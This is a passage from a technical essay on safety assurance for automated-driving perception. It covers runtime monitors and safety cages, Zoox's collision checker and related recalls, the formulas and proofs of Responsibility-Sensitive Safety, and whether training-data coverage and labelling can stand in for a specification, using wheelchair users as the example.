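Plausibility checks are another reply, and could catch Burton's vanishing pedestrian. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) mentions their use against implausible "ghost" vehicles. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested a wider family of monitors that detect and locate perception faults. They recreated realistic failures in a driving simulator and applied the monitors to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The monitors outperformed the baselines, added almost nothing to the computing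 load, and might have prevented accidents. But some of them use machine learning, so a car maker would have another learned component to certify.

The easier question therefore has the most direct support, which comes from the occupancy grid and the model car. The simulator results give some support to monitoring the perception system for faults. None of these experiments measured how many collisions a monitor prevents in ordinary traffic. Restricting where the car may drive makes the monitor's task easier in principle, but the car still has to detect when it has left the permitted conditions.

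### Safety cages

Another way to keep the monitor simple is to have it check the learned component's inputs. Borg and colleagues recommended this in the paper from the Swedish car industry, which the journal accepted in December 2018. Their monitor, which they call a safety cage, checks whether each input resembles the neural network's training data, a task known as novelty detection. If the input differs too much from that data, the cage hands control to a "safe track" that contains no machine learning.

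Earlier cages worked differently. According to Borg and colleagues, Heckemann and his co-authors divided the possible situations into a valid and an invalid area, and the car would make an emergency stop or reduce its service whenever it was about to enter the invalid one. As in Koopman and Wagner's proposal, the complex function needs only ordinary quality management, while the cage must meet the higher ASIL. Adler and his co-authors proposed supervisors tailored to particular malfunctions, so every system may need its own.

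Borg and colleagues drew on a review of 64 papers, six workshops with industry partners and a survey that 49 practitioners answered in July and August 2017. Twenty respondents worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace, and none considered themselves experts in machine learning. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared for it. Of five kinds of solution, the respondents favoured simulated test cases, which 18 rated extremely promising.

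The survey did not offer safety cages as an option, so it provides little evidence about them, although one automotive architect volunteered that autonomous cars would have to stay within "guard rails". Borg and colleagues based their recommendation mainly on the workshops, whose participants strongly encouraged the idea. They also recommended cages because they thought a safety case for one was feasible, given that the industry already uses the concept in the physical structure of cars, and because they believed that neural networks were ready to provide the novelty detection.

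The last reason now looks optimistic, because distance from the training examples predicted errors poorly in Heng and Soh's experiments. A cage based on that distance would let through confident mistakes about scenes that resemble the training examples. The objection about perception also applies to the safe track, which has to bring the vehicle to a stop without the network that was used to perceive the road.

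### Checking the assumptions behind the tests

A monitor that passes its tests may still fail on the road if the tests rest on a false assumption. Koopman and Wagner (2018) addressed this problem in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*. They doubted that companies could establish safety by road testing alone, or by adding simulations and unusual cases without analyzing more carefully what each test is for.

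Their main idea was to use realistic tests to check the simplifications in less realistic ones. Suppose a simulation of the 40-metre rule assumes that the radar measures the gap to within a metre. The developers would learn more by measuring the radar's error on wet roads and behind motorcycles than by repeating the simulated scenario on a test track, which would mostly confirm what they already know. A single bad measurement in those conditions would cast doubt on thousands of simulated passes.

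Koopman and Wagner also wanted developers to treat five questions separately: whether the requirements are right, whether the model of the environment is adequate, whether the driving software behaves correctly, whether it is robust, and whether the test scenarios are sufficient. For learned components, they recommended observability points, places in the architecture where testers can see intermediate results. If the car stops for a pedestrian, testers can check that it detected the pedestrian rather than braking for a shadow. The plan would also include a "driver test" and monitoring throughout the vehicle's life.

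Evaluating the monitors remained an open problem. The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* presents monitors as a promising alternative where the lack of a clear specification prevents formal guarantees. It examines, among other questions, how to derive a monitor's requirements from safety objectives and how to measure whether the monitor works.

### An independent checker in Zoox's robotaxis

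At least one company now has an independent safety layer in driverless cars on public roads. Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether each trajectory the main system plans is safe, and can intervene if it is not. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) calls this unusual.

Zoox's checker resembles the monitor that Koopman and Wagner proposed in 2016, but it has a different role in the safety argument. Koopman and Wagner wanted a certified monitor so that the learned component would not itself have to be proven safe. Zoox assesses the system as a whole, with the checker as an extra layer. The company applies the ISO 26262 process to the vehicle platform, including its sensors, computers and firmware. For the driving software, it relies largely on simulation and driving data to estimate how many miles the car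 will cover per collision, injury or death.

Zoox's description gives no figure for how often the checker intervenes or how many collisions it prevents. The Next Web points out that the company does not publish its fleet's overall estimate or define how much safer than a human driver is safe enough. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

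The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated sudden braking by Zoox vehicles and found that it had contributed to four collisions, three with injuries. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". The agency closed the investigation after a recall and a software update. Its summary does not identify which part of the software braked, so the collisions are not evidence against the checker. However, a false alarm from any monitor that can stop a car could cause the same kind of accident.

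Two other recalls concern errors that good perception alone might not prevent. In April 2025 an empty robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other vehicle would do. A monitor that detected the other car perfectly could make the same mistake if it predicted the car's movements in the same way. A month later Zoox reported that a stopped vehicle might, in rare cases, set off again after losing track of a person lying beside it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a separate system, running in parallel, that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. That system does not help if the person fell there without being hit.

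The Next Web reported that Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis in the summer of 2026 because one had failed to detect heavy smoke and driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. A company can prohibit its cars from operating in heavy smoke, but the restriction works only if the car recognises the smoke.

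## Fixing safe driving by formal rules

A monitor needs limits to enforce, such as a minimum gap to the car ahead, and someone has to show that a car within those limits is safe. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of limits backed by a mathematical proof. The three worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash, since no car can avoid every crash. For example, a driver boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car steers into them.

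RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules. A driver should not run into the car in front, should not cut in recklessly, should not insist on right of way, should take care where the view is blocked, and should avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. These rules restrict how the car moves, whatever software drives it.

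### Dangerous situations and proper responses

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it. RSS defines a safe distance in each direction, based on the cars' current speeds, and calls a situation dangerous when both distances are too short. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. When a car closes in on another in the same lane, the two are already too close sideways, so the car behind must brake. When two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, they must stop moving sideways towards each other.

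At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. A car with a green light must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction, if it has enough distance to do so. Where a building or a parked van blocks the view, the car must allow for a hidden road user but may assume that this road user is moving at a reasonable speed.

The paper treats pedestrians the same way, but with different numbers. In one example, a person standing in a residential street may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. The person covers 25 centimetres while speeding up and another 25 while stopping, so an approaching car must be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away. The calculation assumes that the person stops, which a child chasing a ball may not do.

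### The minimum following distance

For a car following another, the worst case is that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard and the one behind is slow to respond. Let v_r be the rear car's speed and v_f the front car's speed. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it might still accelerate at a rate a. After that it brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking the rules allow. The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect.

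The rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² during its response time, and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car needs v_f²/(2b_max). For the rear car to stop behind the front car, the gap at the start must be at least

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. If the cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, confirms this by going through the four possible patterns of the two speeds.

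Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which the rear car covers in 2.2 seconds at 20 m/s.

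Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 63 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |

Among the realistic changes, the longer response time and the rear car's harder braking change the gap most, each by a little over 19 metres. With both cars at 90 km/h, the original assumptions would require a gap of 62 metres. At that speed, the 40-metre limit in the earlier monitor example would be enough only for a car that can always brake at about 5.3 m/s² or harder.

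### Why the proof works

The safety proof uses induction to show that a car starts out safe and that each step from a safe state leads to another. A stationary car may set off only if its distance from the car ahead is safe. There is no crash if the distance then stays safe. If it becomes too short, the gap at that moment is still d_min, which is exactly enough room for the proper response. The car therefore does not hit the one ahead while it responds, and it ends the response either at a safe distance or at a standstill. If it has stopped, it waits until the distance is safe, and the argument starts again.

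In traffic, a car applies this reasoning to each of its neighbours separately and obeys the strictest of the resulting limits. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at once. The group also proved that no collisions would occur if every road user followed the rules.

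The proof fails if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose the gap is 43 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is then 5 metres shorter than the formula allowed for. If the rear car accelerates through its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 23 km/h.

### What blame leaves out

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they did not make the proper response. At least one party to any collision must be responsible when everyone can see everyone else, but there may be no responsible party when something blocks the view. For example, a car may be following another at the safe distance of 43 metres when the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary car that had been hidden from the follower. The follower may crash, because it would have needed 68 metres to stop for a stationary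 car. It is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was also keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this outcome because a car that always allowed for a hidden stationary vehicle could not drive normally on a motorway.

A harder case is a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and to keep to its normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for hitting them. The fifth rule requires the car to avoid the person if it can, but no rule requires it to slow down beforehand, as many careful drivers would for a group of children at the kerb. If the pedestrian dies, a regulator who counts deaths would include this one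 regardless of blame.

A car can also contribute to a crash that is someone else's fault under RSS. If it brakes hard for no reason, but no harder than b_max, a driver who hits it from behind was following too closely. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat braking for an object that isn't there as a safety-critical perception error, but their definition of responsibility alone would not have caught it. Blame is therefore a weaker criterion for judging the whole car. It is still useful for judging a single decision, because an investigator can check from the recorded speeds and distances whether the car responded properly.

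Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a logic of obligations, which, unlike ordinary logics of software verification, distinguishes what a car will do, can do and ought to do. Their analysis showed a related problem, that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident, and they concluded that RSS needs further refinement.

Someone also has to choose the numbers. A high value for b_max makes the assumptions safer but the driving more timid, and with the extreme value in the last row of the table, traffic could not flow. The proof is equally valid for 24 metres and for 63, so it doesn't determine which to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to fix the values, perhaps separately for human drivers, automated cars and icy roads. There is good reason not to leave this to manufacturers, because they have an interest in where the boundary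 of responsibility lies. Hasuo points out that a clear boundary would relieve them of the risk of unexpected liability.

A court might not accept that boundary either. Hasuo separates the proof that a response avoids a collision from the argument that it respects the five rules. That argument can only be informal because the rules are informal.

### When the car sees the road wrongly

The formula uses the positions and speeds of other road users, which the car can only estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous error: a miss, in which the car takes a dangerous situation for a safe one, and a ghost, in which it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one and may brake hard in front of another car. They want such errors to occur less than once in a billion hours. Confirming that rate directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, which they consider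 unrealistic.

They worry less about small measurement errors, because a car that drives comfortably stays well away from the limits. But they insist on measuring sideways position relative to the lanes. For a stationary car 150 metres ahead, an error of 5 metres is only about 3% of the distance, but it can place that car in the wrong lane. A car approaching at 30 m/s needs to start braking at 3 m/s² if the stationary car is in its lane, and can carry on if it is in another.

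For misses and ghosts, their answer is redundancy. Developers build three subsystems on different technologies, for example with cameras, radar and lidar, and the car goes by the majority. It then makes a dangerous error only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error together. Let p be the highest rate at which any one subsystem produces misses, or produces ghosts. Let c be the factor by which two subsystems err together more often than they would by chance. Then

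P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6cp²

The 6 comes from three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. If the errors are independent, c is 1, and a p of about 1.3 in 100,000 hours is low enough to reach one in a billion. Developers can test each subsystem separately on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, a ten-thousandth of what they would otherwise need, and repeat the test on the same recordings after a major update.

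The saving depends on c being small, and the paper argues for this from how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but may react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there because of particles in the air. These differences are plausible reasons to expect few shared errors of the same kind, but the subsystems may also share errors that come from their software. If developers train the camera and lidar software on recordings from the same streets, both may lack examples of people in wheelchairs.

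Even a few shared causes of failure can make two detectors miss the same pedestrian much more often. If one detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100, a second misses 1 in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100,000 cases. But if 5% of the first detector's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, both miss about 1 person in 2,000. That is 50 times the rate for independent misses, and only half the rate of the second detector alone. Testing each detector separately would not reveal the difference, because each has the same miss rate in both cases.

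The damage is greater at the rates that RSS requires. Two subsystems that each miss a danger once in 100,000 hours should both miss the same one once in 10 billion hours. If 5% of their misses overlap, they do so once in 2 million hours, which is 500 times the permitted rate for all errors. To stay within the target, they could share no more than 1 miss in 10,000. Developers could look for joint misses, but confirming that these happen less than once in a billion hours would take the billion hours that separate testing was meant to save. They can also test for particular shared causes, such as fog or unusual clothing, but only for those they think of. Redundant sensing makes the car safer, but the claim that 100,000 hours are enough assumes that the subsystems' misses are almost independent, which those hours cannot confirm.

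Others have tried to make the rules themselves account for uncertain perception. Hasuo credits Salay and colleagues with a 2020 extension that addresses errors in measuring positions and in recognising objects. For example, if the measured gap may be wrong by 3 metres and the measured speed of the front car by 2 m/s, a cautious car would have to assume the worse value of each, and would therefore need a measured gap of 51 metres instead of 43. This margin covers measurement errors, but not a car that the sensors missed altogether.

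### Later checks of the mathematics

The original proofs were written by hand, and some were only sketches. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a theorem prover and found several inconsistencies. Their main objection is that the formula assumes a car knows every other car's speed without delay, although it does allow for the time the car takes to respond once it recognises a danger. They argued informally that cars using out-of-date speeds would crash.

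If the delay has a known upper limit, a designer can probably answer much of this objection by adding that limit to the response time. A sensing delay of 0.3 seconds would raise ρ in the example to 0.8 seconds and the minimum gap from 43 to 55 metres. Roohi and colleagues wanted a formal proof that any such repair works, but none of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could even express the problem.

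Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A person guides the proof, and the program checks the steps. They proved that two cars in one lane do not collide if they keep to the rules, whether they travel in the same direction or towards each other. For cars travelling in the same direction, the proof relies mainly on the point where the rear car could stop always being behind the one where the front car could stop.

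They also proved that if the cars start even slightly closer than this distance, some sequence of permitted actions ends in a collision. A company therefore cannot reduce the 43 metres without changing one of the assumptions.

The proof does not cover sideways movement. A car has to stop before it can reverse, but it can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping, a case Strauss and Mitsch left for future work. Their model also omits tyre friction and gives the controller exact positions and speeds, so it supports the rules but does not test any neural network that estimates those values.

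Strauss and Mitsch also derived a monitor from the verified model and tested it on a simulated car with a faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the controller kept accelerating for one step after it should have begun to brake. Following the proper response at that point would have prevented the collision.

### From one lane to the whole road

Hasuo emphasises that each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof. The number of scenarios is huge, and following a car in one lane is among the simplest. A complete proof of safety would need rules covering every moment of a journey. Until those exist, he recommends using the available rules in a monitor, which protects the car in the scenarios they cover and leaves the main controller to handle the others as well as it can. The list of rules can grow over time because a correct proof stays correct.

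One extension that Hasuo describes makes the rules less cautious by letting a car swerve as well as brake, so it can keep a shorter gap. Other researchers use RSS to score how safely a car has driven by how far it stayed from the limits. A software library implements some of the rules for use with driving simulators. Mobileye has applied RSS to NHTSA's catalogue of typical pre-crash situations, and Strauss and Mitsch reported in 2023 that the company had made RSS the basis of its self-driving car.

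Supporters have also promoted RSS in standardisation, where Hasuo considers the work on IEEE 2846 particularly notable. The standard covers the assumptions in safety models about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. If companies agreed on these assumptions, an assessor could compare their following distances on the same terms.

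## Can training data take the place of a specification?

A formal rule can set how far a car must stay from a pedestrian, but it doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like. A detector learns that from labelled images. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether a collection of images can replace a written specification.

Koopman and Wagner treated the training set as the de facto requirements, because nothing else records in detail what the detector should do. A company could write rules for collecting the images, such as a minimum share taken at night. Koopman and Wagner thought the rules would then have the same problem, since someone would have to show that they leave nothing out.

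Salay and colleagues agreed that a training set is incomplete, but they doubted that anyone could write a complete specification for perception either, so they were willing to accept partial specifications, data requirements and measures of coverage. Burton and colleagues also relied partly on coverage of critical scenarios. None of the participants in this debate claimed that a training set can be complete, but they disagreed about whether a developer can show that an incomplete one is good enough.

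### What counts as a pedestrian

At a high level, "identify pedestrians" is a complete requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. At the next level down, engineers following the V model have to define a pedestrian, which is harder. For example, "an upright human figure" includes statues and advertising posters but excludes someone who has fallen over. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research by Rouder and Ratcliff as evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. If they are right, better engineering would not remove the need to learn from examples.

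A partial specification, such as the limit on a pedestrian's height, can still catch some errors, such as a giant figure on a billboard being detected as a pedestrian. The limit can't help find a person the detector missed. It could also cause a miss, because a camera system may calculate height from an estimated distance. If the system places a 6-foot person at 20 metres instead of 10, it will calculate a height of 12 feet and discard a real pedestrian.

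Suppose a training set contains 100,000 pedestrians, none of whom uses a wheelchair. The detector may learn, in effect, that a pedestrian walks on two legs. No engineer wrote that requirement, so no reviewer could object to it. Test images from the same streets would have the same gap, so the detector could still score very well on them. It might recognise a wheelchair user by the head and shoulders, but neither the training nor the test would have checked this.

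### Why a small correction reopens the assessment

When testers discover the problem, the obvious remedy is to add pictures of wheelchair users and retrain the model. Because retraining is unstable, the new model may behave differently from the old one on any input. It might find wheelchair users but start to miss children on scooters. The earlier test results apply to a model that the car no longer uses, so Koopman and Wagner argued that even a small change to the data could require complete revalidation.

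How much work this takes depends on the evidence. A company can run a million recorded images through the new model overnight, but it cannot replay a year of driving in which the detector's output affected how the car drove. If developers chose the 500 pictures because of failures on the test set, a better score on that set partly reflects their choice, so they need new images of wheelchair users to find out whether the correction works more widely.

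### Covering pairs instead of combinations

Salay and colleagues proposed using coverage as a surrogate for completeness, as software testers already do. A developer lists the conditions that matter and checks that the data include them. The number of combinations makes this difficult. Ten yes/no conditions, such as whether it is night and whether it is raining, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scenes. Collecting 300 images of each would require 307,200 images, and every further condition would double the total.

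Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed covering every small group of conditions instead. With groups of two, the data must include each pair of settings, such as night with rain, whatever the other conditions are. Ten conditions with two settings each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has four combinations, so there are 180 pairs of settings to cover. One image covers 45 of them, and six well-chosen images can cover all 180. At that rate, 1,800 images would be enough to show every pair of settings at least 300 times.

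Three conditions are enough to show what this leaves out:

| Image | Night | Rain | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

These four images cover all 12 pairs of settings, but none shows a wheelchair user on a rainy night. If the detector fails only when all three conditions occur together, a data set with full pairwise coverage may not reveal the failure. With ten conditions there are 960 triples of settings, and six images can include at most 720 of them.

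A developer can require triples as well, at a higher price. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, 20 conditions with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations but only 1,710 pairs. The number of triples is 30,780. (The paper gives 10,260, which appears to be a slip.)

The measure also allows for importance. Experts give each setting a weight, and the product of the weights is the number of images that a combination needs. For groups of k conditions,

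coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

Here c runs over every combination of settings within every group of k conditions, n(c) is the number of images that show the combination, and w(c) is the number required. The formula takes the smaller of n(c) and w(c) so that extra sunny images cannot make up for missing rainy ones.

Cheng and colleagues give an example with three conditions, each with three settings, and a weight of 2 for every setting. The data set has six images, with three of one combination, two of another and one of a third, and the combinations share no settings. For single settings, each condition needs 3 × 2 = 6 images. At most two images count towards each setting, so each condition has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For pairs of settings, each pair needs 2 × 2 = 4 images. Each pair of conditions has nine pairs of settings, so it needs 36 images but has only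 6, and coverage falls to 18/108, or 17%. A developer who reported only the single-setting figure would make the data look much better.

Their software finds the scenario that would add the most coverage and creates an image of it in a driving simulator. In a demonstration with six conditions, it started from five images and generated six more. The 11 images covered all 69 possible pairs of settings, which exclude driving in the second lane of a one-lane road. At least 61 of the 72 possible combinations still had no image. The demonstration shows that a company could use the method, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether a detector makes fewer errors after training on the fuller set.

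Coverage of a data set also differs from coverage in ordinary software. A program has a definite number of lines, so a tester who has run 90% of them knows what the other 10% are. Coverage of a data set is measured against the experts' list of conditions. If the list doesn't mention wheelchairs, a data set with no wheelchair users can reach 100%. Koopman and Wagner's objection applies fully here, because the experts now have to show that their list is complete.

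### Writing the requirements into the test set

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, suggested using the test data as the requirements specification, which the customer and the developer agree on at the start. The training data would be the design, which the developer may change freely to meet those requirements. Developers ordinarily collect one set of images and split it into training and test data, so both parts have the same gaps and nobody has decided what either should contain.

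In one illustration, the test data consist of 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition has its own target, which for pedestrians is 90% correct by day and 85% at night. If pedestrians appear in the same proportions, these targets average 88%. A detector could also average 88% by recognising 95% of pedestrians in the first three conditions and only 25% on rainy nights. It would then meet a single overall target of 88% despite falling far short of the separate target for rainy nights.

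For the list of conditions, Kuwajima and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP, a hand-compiled catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong in computer vision. Checking test data against such a catalogue is less likely to miss a condition than relying on one team's memory. Kuwajima and colleagues still consider the completeness of test data an open problem. Their proposal answers part of Koopman and Wagner's complaint, because it produces a document that reviewers can criticise before training begins.

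### Seven sources of perceptual uncertainty

Poor coverage is only one of the ways data can make a detector unreliable. Czarnecki and Salay (2019) list others in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, a position paper from a 2018 workshop. They took their approach from the international guide to uncertainty in measurement, under which engineers must identify and assess every source of error because nobody can know the true value of a measured quantity. They argued that perception is also a kind of measurement, and that a test-set score is only one piece of information about how far to trust it.

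They identified seven factors. The examples below are illustrations, and the last column gives the evidence that Czarnecki and Salay wanted for each:

| Factor | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the class | Is someone in a powered wheelchair a pedestrian? | Expert review, and how often labellers disagree |
| Coverage during development | No image shows a wheelchair user at night | Counts of each listed feature, and field data to find unlisted ones |
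| The situation | A parked van hides half of the person | Tests at different distances, light levels and degrees of occlusion |
| The sensor | The camera is too coarse to show a distant child | Studies of how the result changes with the sensor's properties |
| The labels | A labeller overlooks a person in shadow | Established methods for measuring and reducing labelling errors |
| The model | Confidence is low for people lying down | Confidence estimates during operation |
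| The operational domain | It snows, and no training image shows snow | How often a novelty detector flags an input |

The factors affect one another. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor the occupant of a vehicle. Whether this includes someone in a powered wheelchair depends on whether the wheelchair is a vehicle. If the company leaves the question open, the people who plan the recordings may not look for wheelchair users, and two labellers may treat the same person differently. The model then trains on a few examples with contradictory labels. An hour spent on the definition could therefore prevent errors that would be hard to remove through later testing.

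Counting how often each feature appears requires labellers to record clothing, lighting, how much of the person is visible and anything else on the company's list, as well as the class. This is extra work, but nobody can calculate projection coverage without it.

The novelty detector in the last row might be an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image probably differs from the training images. The share of road images it rebuilds badly is an estimate of how far the road departs from the training data.

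Czarnecki and Salay did not quantify any of this. They left it to later work to determine each factor's effect, develop methods for controlling it and build the argument connecting the evidence to a safety case. An assessor could use the list to find a neglected source of error, but not to calculate the detector's uncertainty.

### How good are the labels?

Researchers have since measured one of the seven factors in some detail. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes filmed from a car. They reported that at least 18% of these labels were missing or inaccurate, and that automatic methods for finding such errors missed up to 66% of them. These methods start from a trained detector's predictions, so they are unlikely to flag a person whom both the labellers and the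 detector overlooked.

Careful labelling takes a lot of time. Drawing and checking one box took almost four minutes of people's time in total, with an average of 48 answers to simple questions about each object. At that rate, labelling a million pedestrians would take more than 60,000 hours.

The questions also show how a definition can exclude people without anyone intending it. Annotators said whether each object was a real human and what the person was doing. The probability that the object was a pedestrian was the share who answered "human" multiplied by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". "Sitting or lying down" and "riding or driving a vehicle" were separate answers. If all the annotators recognised a wheelchair user as human but only 2 out of 11 chose "walking, running or standing", the probability would be 0.18. KITTI has a separate class for sitting people, which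 may explain the rule, but a developer who trained only on the pedestrian class could leave out most wheelchair users.

Much of the same team later relabelled four collections for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) and raised the number of marked objects in KITTI from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60%. Many of the added objects were small, or lay in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled. But counting only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the missing labels came to 2.4% of the original number in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes.

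The stricter count is not necessarily the right one for safety. KITTI's camera has a focal length of roughly 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres, but the car in the earlier stopping-distance example had to begin looking for a pedestrian at 40 metres.

Correcting the labels changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking mostly the same, so the original labels were usually good enough to show which of two detectors was better. But a safety case needs the actual miss rate, which even a few missing labels can distort. Suppose test images show 1,000 people, of whom 24 have no label because they are hard to see. If the detector misses 10 of the 976 labelled people and 12 of the 24 unlabelled people, the measured miss rate is 1.0%, but the true rate is 2.2%.

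The relabelled data was also incomplete. Experts who examined a sample of KITTI images found that the new labels omitted about 12% of the visible objects, compared with 42% for the original labels.

### Rare people and synthetic images

The wheelchair example turned out to describe a real gap in training data. *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) reports that most training data under-represent vulnerable pedestrians. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, note that the major driving collections, including KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes and Waymo's, do not distinguish people who use mobility aids from other pedestrians. A developer who relies on these labels cannot count the wheelchair users in the data. According to *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), an existing set of more than 17,000 images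 of people with mobility aids contains only indoor scenes.

Liu and colleagues filled part of the gap with over 28,000 outdoor images, all filmed on a single day in one car park from a pole four metres high. The images show only three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, used by graduate students who do not need them. Another thousand frames of the same chair would add data but not much variety. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) warns that wheelchairs do not all look alike and that classifiers may memorise the texture of particular devices or the background of the photographs.

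Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on their images before testing them, so the results do not show how often a detector trained on ordinary driving data would miss a wheelchair user. A safety case would need that figure. The test images would also show the same car park and the same seven mobility aids as the training images.

In his University of York post, Burton expected developers to use simulation and synthetic data for situations too rare or too dangerous to cover in vehicle tests. *WheelPose* (2024) used computer-generated images of wheelchair users to train software that locates the parts of a person's body in a picture. The software became better at detecting wheelchair users and at separating the body from the chair. But when a person's legs were missing, it predicted legs where a wheelchair user's legs would usually be. The synthetic data had corrected the unwritten requirement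 that people walk, but added a requirement that wheelchair users have two legs in the usual position.

Synthetic images therefore carry the assumptions of whoever makes them. Cheng and colleagues could also pass a simulated scene through a network that makes it look more realistic, and that network has its own training data. A company can check for such effects by comparing results on real and synthetic images of the same kind. If the detector finds 97% of simulated pedestrians in daylight and 96% of real ones, the simulation is probably adequate for daylight. But there may be too few real images of a child running out between parked cars to make the comparison, and the company needed synthetic images for that case. Synthetic images are more convincing as training material, or as a way to find failures, than as proof that a rare failure does not occur.

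### What would settle the dispute

Published guidance has moved towards the position of Salay and colleagues. ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a dataset life cycle, and under York's AMLAS, developers write requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. Koopman and Wagner's question is now a routine part of the safety argument, but the guidance does not answer it, so a developer still has to choose how many wheelchair users the dataset needs and defend that number to an assessor.

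An experiment could test how serious their objection is. Several teams would write data requirements for the same operational design domain, collect images until they met all their own requirements, and train a detector. Each team would also train a comparison detector on the same number of randomly chosen images. Another group would then film the domain independently, look for people and conditions that none of the requirements mentioned, and count each detector's misses per person.

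If the detectors with better coverage missed fewer people even in unlisted conditions, coverage would be a useful surrogate for completeness. If they improved only in the listed conditions, a detector's safety would depend on the quality of the list, as Koopman and Wagner feared. Broad agreement among the teams' lists, and between those lists and the independent group's findings, would suggest that experts can describe a limited domain fairly well. If each team had thought of important conditions that the others missed, an assessor would have little reason to trust any one company's list.

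## Can the trained model itself supply evidence of safety?

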